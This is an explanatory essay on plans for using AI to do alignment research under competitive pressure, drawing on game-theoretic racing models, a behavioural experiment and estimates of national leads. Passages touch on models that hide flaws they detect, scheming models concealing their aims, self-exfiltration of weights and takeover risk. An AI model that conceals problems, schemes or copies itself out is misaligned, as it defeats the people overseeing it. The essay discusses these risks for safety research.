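# How one-shot and generational plans for AI-assisted alignment hold up under competitive pressure

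## The two plans and the pressures on them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, even when those people cannot check the results. Chatbot developers have mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell good work from bad. As OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says, people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, usually called superintelligence, so the existing techniques will not extend to such systems.

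AI could do the missing alignment research under either a one-shot or a generational plan. In a one-shot plan, the developer contains one capable system, has it work for a long period on designing a safe successor, and then hands over to that successor once. In a generational plan, the developer aligns each released model well enough that it can help align the next. Both plans take months of staff time and computing that the developer could have used to get ahead, while rivals, deadlines and investors press it to do so.

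### Why anyone would use AI to align AI

In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, observed that his field had more ideas than researchers to pursue them, and that humans might never find a complete solution on their own. So he proposed a smaller target, which he called a minimal viable product, a term borrowed from start-ups. This would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the research that would align stronger systems. It would not have to outthink the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try many more things at once.

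The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the proposal a fuller defence in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. Building an aligned AI researcher, he reasons, is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the researcher and finish the job with its help. People who couldn't build the superintelligence unaided might still manage to build the researcher, which could then help them. Carlsmith worries most about speed. AI might take over capability research, which makes models more powerful, while safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm, still depends on slow and scarce humans.

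The less work is left to people, the more automation can speed up alignment research. Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he wanted 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks automated. If people still do a share *s* of the work at their old pace, and the machines' share takes almost no time, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/*s*. Automating half the work would therefore at most double output, while automating 99 per cent could raise it up to a hundredfold and 99.9 per cent up to a thousandfold.

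Nobody should hand over that much work without a way to check it. Leike's answer, which he also gave to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, is that judging alignment research is easier than producing it. A second model can help with the judging, for example by writing a critique of some code. A person who would never have spotted a bug can confirm it once the critique points it out. The person and the model can then supervise progressively harder tasks together.

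Filan raised the worry that such a chain might only train models to write critiques that sound right. Leike proposed a way to measure this. Researchers would plant a subtle flaw in a good answer, train a copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the original, and compare the copy's success rate with how often the model mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. A large gap would mean that the model can detect problems it does not report. Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can settle than about conceptual work, which is tested mainly by people thinking hard about it and on which experts already disagree.

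A more basic doubt is that an AI good enough to do alignment research may already be dangerous, because it has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about misalignment. If developers have managed to align it, there may be little left for it to solve. Leike called this an empirical question, since nobody knows in which order the skills will arrive. Developers can measure how useful a model is for research and, separately, how good it is at copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company. He also granted that such a model could speed up capability research, but replied that large training runs take months, during which the system is available for safety work, and that alignment gains more from the same help because it is the smaller field. His reply assumes that the developer spends those months on safety.

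### The one-shot plan

The one-shot plan descends from proposals to build an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their "oracle AI" does not act in the world except by answering, and the authors, who went through various methods of controlling it, found considerable challenges even in so narrow a design. The attraction is easy to see all the same. A developer with a working oracle could ask it how to build a more capable AI that is safe, without first giving it the means to act. As a sequence, the plan looks like this:

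1. The developer trains a model that can do alignment research at about the level of the best human experts.
2. It keeps the model away from customers and the open internet. The months that follow are the contained design period.
3. The model works on safety research and on the design of a successor, while people, with help from other AI systems, check what it produces.
4. When the developer trusts the design, it builds the successor and hands over.

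The handoff is the point at which people entrust further safety research, or the design of the successor, mainly to AI systems. Carlsmith distinguishes it from having an automated researcher. People can keep checking such a researcher's work for a long time, and this need not slow it down if they step in only when they find a problem. In a one-shot plan, the handoff happens once, with no later round to correct it.

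This kind of plan makes most sense to someone who expects AI to advance in a sudden jump. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to hold this view. It expected AI to go abruptly from solving toy problems to changing the world, and thought that until then a developer could only practice by treating weak systems with more caution than their power seemed to call for. OpenAI gives as an example its initial decision not to release GPT-2, an early language model.

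### The generational plan

Leike's minimal system supplies half of the generational plan: a model that is aligned enough helps to align a stronger one, which helps with the one after. The other half is OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, argued for releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from their use, so that society would rarely face "one shot to get it right". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans.) The 2025 statement treats the first AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems. On that view the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing models helps safety. The steps repeat:

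1. The developer aligns its current model well enough to sell it and to trust it with some research tasks.
2. It releases the model and studies how people use it and how it fails.
3. Its researchers use the model to look for flaws, run experiments and judge the output of newer models.
4. They apply what they have learned to the next model, which must pass a release gate, a set of tests and thresholds, before it goes on sale. Then the cycle starts again.

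In the generational plan, people hand over work gradually, one type of task at a time. Leike expected ordinary progress in machine learning to automate running experiments, and thought alignment researchers' own job was to automate the rest, especially deciding which experiments are worth running. OpenAI lists some early cases of models helping with safety: AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws, GPT-4 helped draft content policy, and the company used o1's reasoning ability to improve that model's own alignment. In the same statement, OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

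A company can practise iterative deployment without using any of its models for safety research. This release policy becomes a generational plan only when each model helps align the next.

### Superalignment, which mixed the two

OpenAI's Superalignment programme, which the company announced in July 2023 and wound up in May 2024, is the best-known attempt to put such ideas into practice. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and running it on vast amounts of computing. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing it had secured by the time of the announcement, but half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share.

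Leike set interim goals by working backwards from the date. After two years, the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher. After three, the researcher should be mostly finished, leaving about a year for it to help align superintelligence. The team also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them.

Much of this looks like a one-shot plan, with one target system and one date. Leike pointed out to Filan that the automated researcher would not have to compete in the market. Safety measures that make a chatbot less capable drive away customers, and researchers call that loss of capability the alignment tax. An automated researcher used internally had to be useful only to OpenAI, so the company could accept a higher alignment tax on it.

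But Leike expected the system to solve superintelligence alignment in stages. It would first work out how to align its next iteration, which would take on a wider range of problems, and so on. He also wanted an interim test of whether the team's techniques helped to align GPT-5, a future model at the time. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept selling models, and other teams did the alignment work on those products. Leike estimated that these teams probably had more than a hundred people.

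### Racing, deadlines and investors

Racing means developing AI faster than the developers would jointly choose, because each gains by arriving first. The pressure to race depends on the lead, which is the number of months a rival would need to match the leading developer's present capability. A developer that stops for safety work loses some of its lead. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in 2023 by pointing to a clause in its charter about assisting other organisations, instead of racing them, late in the development of AGI.

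A deadline is the date when the safety work has to end, whatever state it is in. It may be set by the lead, a product launch or a public target, such as Superalignment's mid-2027. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built *What's the short timeline plan?* around a hypothetical laboratory that expects AGI by 2027, will carry out whatever plan he gives it, and will not accept more than three months' delay. Leike chose Superalignment's four-year deadline partly so that the results would arrive in time to be useful if AI progressed fast. Asked what would happen if the team missed the date, he said that it would have to tell the public, and that the next step would depend on the state of the world, including whether anyone could get more time.

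Investors who expect revenue or growth would put pressure on a developer even if it had no competitors. Leike gave Filan the hypothetical example of a model that is probably aligned but still worries a few experts. Releasing it would earn a billion dollars a week, a figure he meant to be wild. The company delays release for a week, the experts' tests are inconclusive, and they ask for more time, with each further week costing another billion. Filan added that holding back a model that could be doing alignment research might itself have a safety downside, and Leike agreed. In 2023 OpenAI presented its cap on shareholders' returns, and the nonprofit that governed the company, as protection against incentives of this kind.

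The pressures tend to arrive together, since a rival's launch can both push a company to launch sooner and worry its investors. They still need different remedies, because an agreement among developers could ease racing without helping a company whose investors want their money back.

### What each plan needs, and who favours it

| Requirement | One-shot plan | Generational plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted time | One long block, until the successor's design is ready | Many short blocks, between one release and the next |
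| Secrecy | High throughout: a thief who copies the model or its methods can erase the lead | Partial: the company guards the weights, but customers use the model |
| Money before any product | Enough for the whole design period | Little after the first release, since sales help pay for later models |
| Tolerance of visible failures | Little before the handoff, because outsiders see little of the work | A good deal, because the developer learns from failures in public use |
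| Restraint by rivals | Enough for the lead to outlast the design period | Enough that nobody feels forced to skip the alignment work between releases |

The one-shot structure appeals to people who expect an abrupt jump in capability or who distrust commercial incentives. The company closest to it is Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. The generational structure suits a company that already has products, and OpenAI has been its most explicit advocate. The Decoder, a technology news site, remarked that learning from today's systems fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected more sharply to the 2025 statement. Fortune (2025) reported his view that it tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research,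 a safety research organisation, instead sorts strategies into Plans A to D, according to how much willingness there is to slow down.

Most developers don't follow either plan in pure form, and most people who write plans for them don't propose either in pure form. Hobbhahn, for example, assumes that nobody stops racing. In Hobbhahn's plan, the developer keeps its most advanced model from the public and uses it largely for safety research, perhaps compressing a century of human work into less than a year. This resembles a contained design period, but the research then goes into making the next system sufficiently aligned, as in a generational plan.

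OpenAI hedges too. In its 2025 statement, it says it may limit a risky model to trusted users, or release technologies the AI has developed but not the AI itself, which is close to how one would use an oracle. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it nears AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can build its own more capable successors. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model for long-running tasks that had failed, during limited use by the company's own staff, in ways its existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment, though this deployment was internal.

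## How a race changes the price of delay

Waiting costs a developer money even when it has no rivals, because its income arrives later. In a race, the developer may also lose the market to a rival that did not wait. Several economists and game theorists have tried to work out how much rivalry adds to this cost and whether developers could still slow down together. Nobody has data on a race to superintelligence, so most of this work is mathematical. It is most useful for identifying what a developer's willingness to wait depends on.

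### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest model, in which *n* developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; if it doesn't work, there is a disaster. Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, the developers don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

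Suppose no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. A developer that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth *e* times the safety level. But with probability 1/*n* the developer would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when every developer's safety level is µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every developer chooses full safety. In either case, no developer can do better by changing only its own choice, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

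With µ and *e* both equal to 1, a race between two developers carries a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and a race between five carries an 80 per cent risk. If enmity (*e*) falls to one half, two developers take full precautions, and the risk with five falls to 60 per cent. A larger µ also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and a developer gains little by skipping precautions.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when developers know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two developers, full enmity and µ equal to 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, one third if each developer knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to give up safety, and close races are fairly common with public information. When each developer knows only its own capability,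 only weak developers take risks, so a disaster can happen only if the winner is weak. Adding developers makes a weak winner less likely, so more competitors can mean less risk in this case if capability matters enough. When both µ and enmity are low, however, public information can be safer than private information.

The developers in this model choose once, and safety lowers their score in a contest. They don't learn anything by waiting, so the model can't be used to estimate how much safety a month of delay would add.

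### The hurdle for one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) states the trade-off in months. His model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 per cent, so each developer chooses only its capability share, which stays constant throughout the period. A larger capability share shortens the period. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them stood to gain.

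The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has yet happened. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards over a period. For example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent. Delay lowers the cumulative hazard by giving safety researchers time to learn things that make every later model less dangerous, but it also raises the cumulative hazard by keeping the existing model in use for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*. In his calibration, *V* would be negative if safety researchers learned nothing, because waiting would only prolong the exposure.

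A developer level with its rivals can decide whether to wait another month as follows:

1. *V* is the fall in cumulative hazard if all *N* developers wait. Each developer's work accounts for one *N*th of the hazard, so a developer that waits alone lowers it by only *V*/*N*.
2. Waiting delays the developer's payoff by a month, which costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate.
3. Waiting also worsens its chance of winning the commercial prize. How much worse depends on κ, the contest sensitivity, which measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds. A month's delay lowers the developer's chance of winning from 1/*N* by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a fraction of its expected payoff, it loses κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of everything the developers would be worth at the end.
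4. The developer therefore waits only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives the condition:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Under a common rule, which here sets one research share for every developer, all of them wait together. The whole of *V* therefore counts, and the prize doesn't affect the decision because nobody's position changes. The developers should accept another month whenever *V* is at least *r*.

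Gan's main case has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, and a prize worth half of the industry's final value. He sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of both rivals would have a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were level.

Under a common rule, a month of delay must cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points to be worth taking. If the developers choose separately but a lottery decides who wins the prize, the threshold triples to 0.75 points, because each developer ignores the two thirds of the benefit that goes to its rivals. If they race for the prize instead, the contest adds another 7.5 points (0.075 × 2 × 0.5), for a total of 8.25, which Gan rounds to 8.3 per cent a month. Racing developers therefore turn down months of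 delay whose benefits would be up to 33 times the losses if everyone delayed together.

### What racing and restraint achieve

Gan's calculations give these outcomes for different numbers of developers and different rules:

| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
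| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row comes close to a ban on capability research. Progress continues only because Gan assumes that the available computing doubles every six months, so even 0.06 per cent of it is a large amount by the end. The fall in risk from 75 to 6 per cent therefore requires nearly six years of very slow development. A delay of at most 12 months is easier to imagine, though it is still four times what Hobbhahn's hypothetical laboratory would accept, and the risk remains 47 per cent even if the limit binds every developer.

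Restraint by one developer lowers the risk far less than a common rule would. If one developer adopts the 0.06 per cent share and the other two respond in their own interest, those two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. With milder restraint, this proportion is only slightly higher. If one developer cuts its share to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, while the same limit applied to everyone would lower it to 52 per cent.

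When one of three evenly matched developers slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. They also slow down if the prize is more than three times what a surviving loser keeps, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly three times that amount, so the rivals don't change their speed. The three also could not rely on promises to keep to the common pace, because each would gain by breaking its promise.

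Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, under which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. The accord changes no term in the hurdle, so in his model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety. If all three developers in the model raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. That figure assumes they also speed up by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall further if they did not. With the same safety share and a common rule, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

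Complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every developer published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would face all the risk its own research added. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### How much weight the numbers bear

The inputs to these calculations are judgements about a scenario. Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent risk and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. To set the contest sensitivity, κ, he assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research, then chose the value that would make them do so. The 8.3 per cent figure is therefore the hurdle needed to explain the assumed speed, and is not based on evidence about real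 companies.

The qualitative finding is more robust. If fast development is as dangerous as Gan assumes, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses cannot fully explain why anyone would race that hard, so the prize for speed must account for the rest. But this finding also depends on the level of danger. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk from 75 to 25 per cent, the hurdle drops to 1.7 per cent a month and a common rule reduces the risk to about 4 per cent.

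How much of the gap between racing and a common rule is due to the contest also depends on the order of calculation. In Gan's main case, removing the prize for speed first closes 91 per cent of the gap. If each developer already counts all the hazard it creates, removing the prize closes only 39 per cent. These two figures average 65 per cent, and the average falls to 44 per cent in the less dangerous case. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed.

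Some of the simplifications affect plans to use AI for alignment. Gan assumes that a month of safety research produces the same amount of knowledge however capable the models are, but both the one-shot and the generational plan rest on the hope that more capable models will do the research faster. He also counts no danger after the takeoff period, reasoning that a very capable AI that is still under control could help align its successors. This assumes the handoff will succeed, which a one-shot plan has to establish.

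The largest omission in Gan's model is revenue during development. Developers serve customers, but the income does not count toward their payoff. The four developers in the fastest race put 95 per cent of their computing into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, which leaves nothing for customers, and no company could run that way for long.

Adding the revenue could change the result in either direction. A company with a profitable product has more to lose from a catastrophe and a reason to keep its computing power for paying customers. But a better model sells better, so delay would reduce its sales as well as weaken its competitive position. Because the generational plan depends on this revenue, Gan's hurdle is not enough to determine how long a developer following that plan would wait.

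### When development pays along the way

An older model, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), does include income before the finish. Developers race over *W* steps and share a market benefit *b* at each step, and the winner takes a prize *B* at the end. A safe developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed *s* but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback rises with the share of steps it took unsafely. Regulators may also catch it, in which case it earns nothing for that step.

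In the simulation, a population of 100 players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some always develop safely, some never do, and the rest begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move.

Speed matters most when the prize per step, *B*/*W*, is much larger than the income from each step, *b*, as it is when the finish is near. Everyone would be better off developing safely once the setback probability exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but players prefer safety only above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because an unsafe player takes the whole prize against a safe opponent and shares it with an unsafe one, while a safe player gets a share only against another safe player.

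At a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, players race even though they would all gain from stopping. The paper concludes that restrictions would do harm below 33 per cent, because fast development is better for the players there.

If *B*/*W* is much smaller than *b*, the final prize hardly matters and a setback puts a long stream of income at risk. In the paper's example with a 60 per cent setback probability, safe players and players who copy their opponent's last move take over the population. Regular revenue can therefore support caution, at least when companies expect it to outweigh the winner's prize. The model may make caution easier than it would be in practice, because a setback mainly harms the developer that caused it. According to the paper, the results hold when the damage is shared, but a population of a hundred imitators is still a rough approximation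 of a few companies that watch each other closely.

### When developers can hold each other back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this kind of watching. Two firms earn profits continuously and can set their speed anywhere from 0 to 1 at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. If it goes above that level, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

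A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and falls at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. In the pacing strategy, two firms with equal capability advance exactly as fast as safety research does. If one is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up. In the racing strategy, both always advance at full speed.

Whether either strategy can last depends on the effective hazard, a single constant rate that summarises how costly the danger makes a race that starts from the safe level:

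- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together.
- If it lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. This cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by keeping to the safe pace while its rival races.

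The middle range best matches a company that says it would slow down if others did. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would earn more if both paced. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race if it expects no restraint in return.

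Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the hazard is higher or firms are more patient. Faster safety research narrows the gap between the safe speed and the maximum speed, so a firm gains less by racing. This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI to do alignment work, but in the model safety research advances by itself, without either firm having to spend anything on it.

Pacing becomes harder when firms cannot see each other's progress. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag *L*, until the firm deploys them. A firm that secretly goes from the safe pace to full speed gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is one year, that lead would equal six months of progress at full speed.

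The rival may then race too, but the company that cheated keeps its lead. So in the middle range, as long as the hazard never rises too high, pacing can survive only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting progress before a model is deployed.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous, but the developers in their model choose only once. They can use the information to decide how much safety to give up, and their rivals cannot respond. When firms choose repeatedly, they can also use what they know about each other to reward restraint and respond to breaches.

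Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress leaves out the risk from AI systems that are never deployed. A powerful system kept inside a company might still cause a disaster.

### An experiment with paid participants

People may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2.

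A winning company that had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Participants could see both companies' progress, previous choices and accumulated risk. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

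Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time at 60 per cent risk and 56.4 per cent at 90 per cent risk, a negligible standardised difference (Cohen's *d* = −0.027). In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the Unsafe rate was 64 per cent, about a third of a standard deviation from each of the other groups. Participants therefore responded to risk but hardly distinguished between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent.

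The opponent's last move was a better predictor of a participant's choice. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that the participant would choose it too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis included (log-odds of 0.607 to 0.863). Some of this may be because the two people in a pair happened to be similarly reckless. In the analysis planned in advance, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were about 1.3 times as high (log-odds of 0.282), and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

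The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (log-odds of −0.296, *p* = 0.048, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold). When the participant had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The reduction in Unsafe choices is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis leaves out the participant's first choice.

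Fernández Domingos and Han present these findings as exploratory and do not claim that they show cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have chosen without one. The prize was far larger than the few points available each round, so the experiment tested a race for a final prize. A race between companies that depend on current sales might look different.

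### One long delay and many short ones

In Gan's contest, only the date of arrival affects the prize. A developer's chance of winning falls from 33 to about 17 per cent if it finishes 12 months after two equally matched rivals, whether it waited once for a year or four times for three months. Splitting a delay into shorter ones therefore does not by itself reduce the harm to its chances. Gan's racing developers have also already delayed for as long as it benefits them, so either plan needs the rivals to slow down too, or a reason to wait that his model leaves out.

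The timing of the delay matters. In Gan's main case, three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which racing developers cross in about the last three months. Safety knowledge gained before then protects against most of the danger, and a developer that pauses early has a weaker, less dangerous model while it waits. This favours the generational plan, which does some of its alignment work early.

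A one-shot plan has to wait until a model can do expert alignment research, so much of its delay comes late. The plan can make up for this only if the contained model is much more productive at safety research than people and earlier models were. Gan assumes a fixed rate of learning, which rules out such a gain, though the model may in fact be that much more productive.

The two plans also differ in what rivals can see. During a contained design period, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is working on safety or building a lead. Fudenberg and Koh's result implies that a long design period would make mutual restraint harder, unless the developer lets someone inspect its work. With regular releases, rivals learn of a breach sooner.

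But repeated delays also give rivals more chances to copy a developer that skips one. If companies react as the participants in the experiment did, a developer that skips its safety work before one release makes others more likely to skip theirs before the next. A single long delay offers fewer such chances, although a rival that learns of it may use the time to get ahead.

Revenue helps the generational plan as long as developers care more about their current business than about winning the race outright. By Han and colleagues' reasoning, this support should weaken as the race nears its end, because the same prize is spread over fewer remaining steps. A company might keep to its release gates for years while sales matter most, then find them hardest to keep in the last few generations, when the models are most dangerous.

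## The one-shot plan: how long a design period a lead can pay for

A developer that follows the one-shot plan has to design the successor, check the design, build it and hand over before its lead runs out. Suppose a rival needs nine months to reach the developer's present capability. If building and testing the successor takes three of those months, and the developer wants to keep one in reserve, the contained design period can last at most five. If it runs over by more than the reserve month, the rival catches up before the handover, perhaps with a less safe system.

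### Who supplies the time

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives each of his plans a different amount of time, depending on who is willing to slow down:

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
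| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing | Almost none |

In Plan E, hardly anyone makes an effort, and the main task is to create some political will. Greenblatt's personal estimates of the risk of an AI takeover are 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. He thinks people who work on safety should mostly prepare for Plans C and D, in which they would have months or less. In Plan C, the company aims for a quick handoff that may be rather improvised. In Plan D, the company doesn't stop, so there is no contained design period. The small team gets what safety research it can out of the models and tries to make a handoff plausibly safe.

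The AI Futures Project sets out a detailed Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach a deal in 2029, let AI advance no further than the level of top human experts between 2030 and 2035, and then pause until 2040 while researchers improve alignment. AI research is public throughout. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing capacity the other has built since the deal began, because that spare capacity could otherwise power a very fast race.

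No company has a ten-year lead. Without an international deal, a one-shot plan is limited to the time that a company or a single government can secure on its own.

### How long the lead is

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The second figure is larger because Chinese companies make much of their progress by using American research methods and training their models on the answers of American models (distillation). If American development stopped, they would soon have no new methods or models to draw on.

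ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches similar figures by a different method. It cites the research organisation Epoch AI, which found Chinese models about seven months behind on average. It also cites the think tank IFP, which calculated that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

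This helps the one-shot plan, since nobody outside can distil a model that the developer keeps from customers. The contained design period therefore slows the foreign rival as well as the leader, but only if the other American companies also stop releasing better models. Otherwise Chinese developers can learn from those models instead. One of those American companies may also be a much closer rival to the leader than anyone in China. Because the lead of four to eight months is a national one, a single company can use it only if its domestic competitors wait too.

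Some evidence suggests that the lead is shorter. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed". The best American model was ahead by 2.7 per cent in March. A difference in scores is hard to convert into months, though. Comparisons of released models also leave out those that companies keep private, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

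Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives less weight to the length of a lead in months. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and this advantage should matter more as AI improves, because computing power can then be used to run more AI researchers. A country that slowed down for a while might be able to make up the lost ground. This is somewhat reassuring for a government considering Plan B, but much less so for a company whose nearest rival has similar computing power.

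### When to stop and what to do with the months

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote an alignment roadmap to accompany *AI 2040*. Despite the company it keeps, the roadmap is mostly about Plan C. It assumes that a responsible company leads by between one and twelve months and would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover, although it still wants to win. The company proceeds in four phases:

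1. It prepares while its models are too weak to pose a major danger or to speed up safety work much.
2. Once AI makes the labour of AI research about three times as fast, the company puts its models to work on safety while it trains stronger ones. It also starts to guard against scheming, in which a model hides aims of its own behind good behaviour.
3. It pauses when its models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, if only it could trust them. This pause serves as the contained design period and uses up most of the lead.
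4. It hands over, with enough of the lead left for the AI systems to work safely on their successors.

The roadmap puts the pause this late because stronger models get more safety work done per month and give researchers something closer to the real problem to study. This reasoning depends on the company being able to control its models until then, that is, to stop them from doing serious harm even if they are scheming. If it can't, it should pause sooner. It can also pause sooner if its lead is long. And if its security is so poor that rivals advance mainly by stealing from it, slowing down early barely shrinks its lead.

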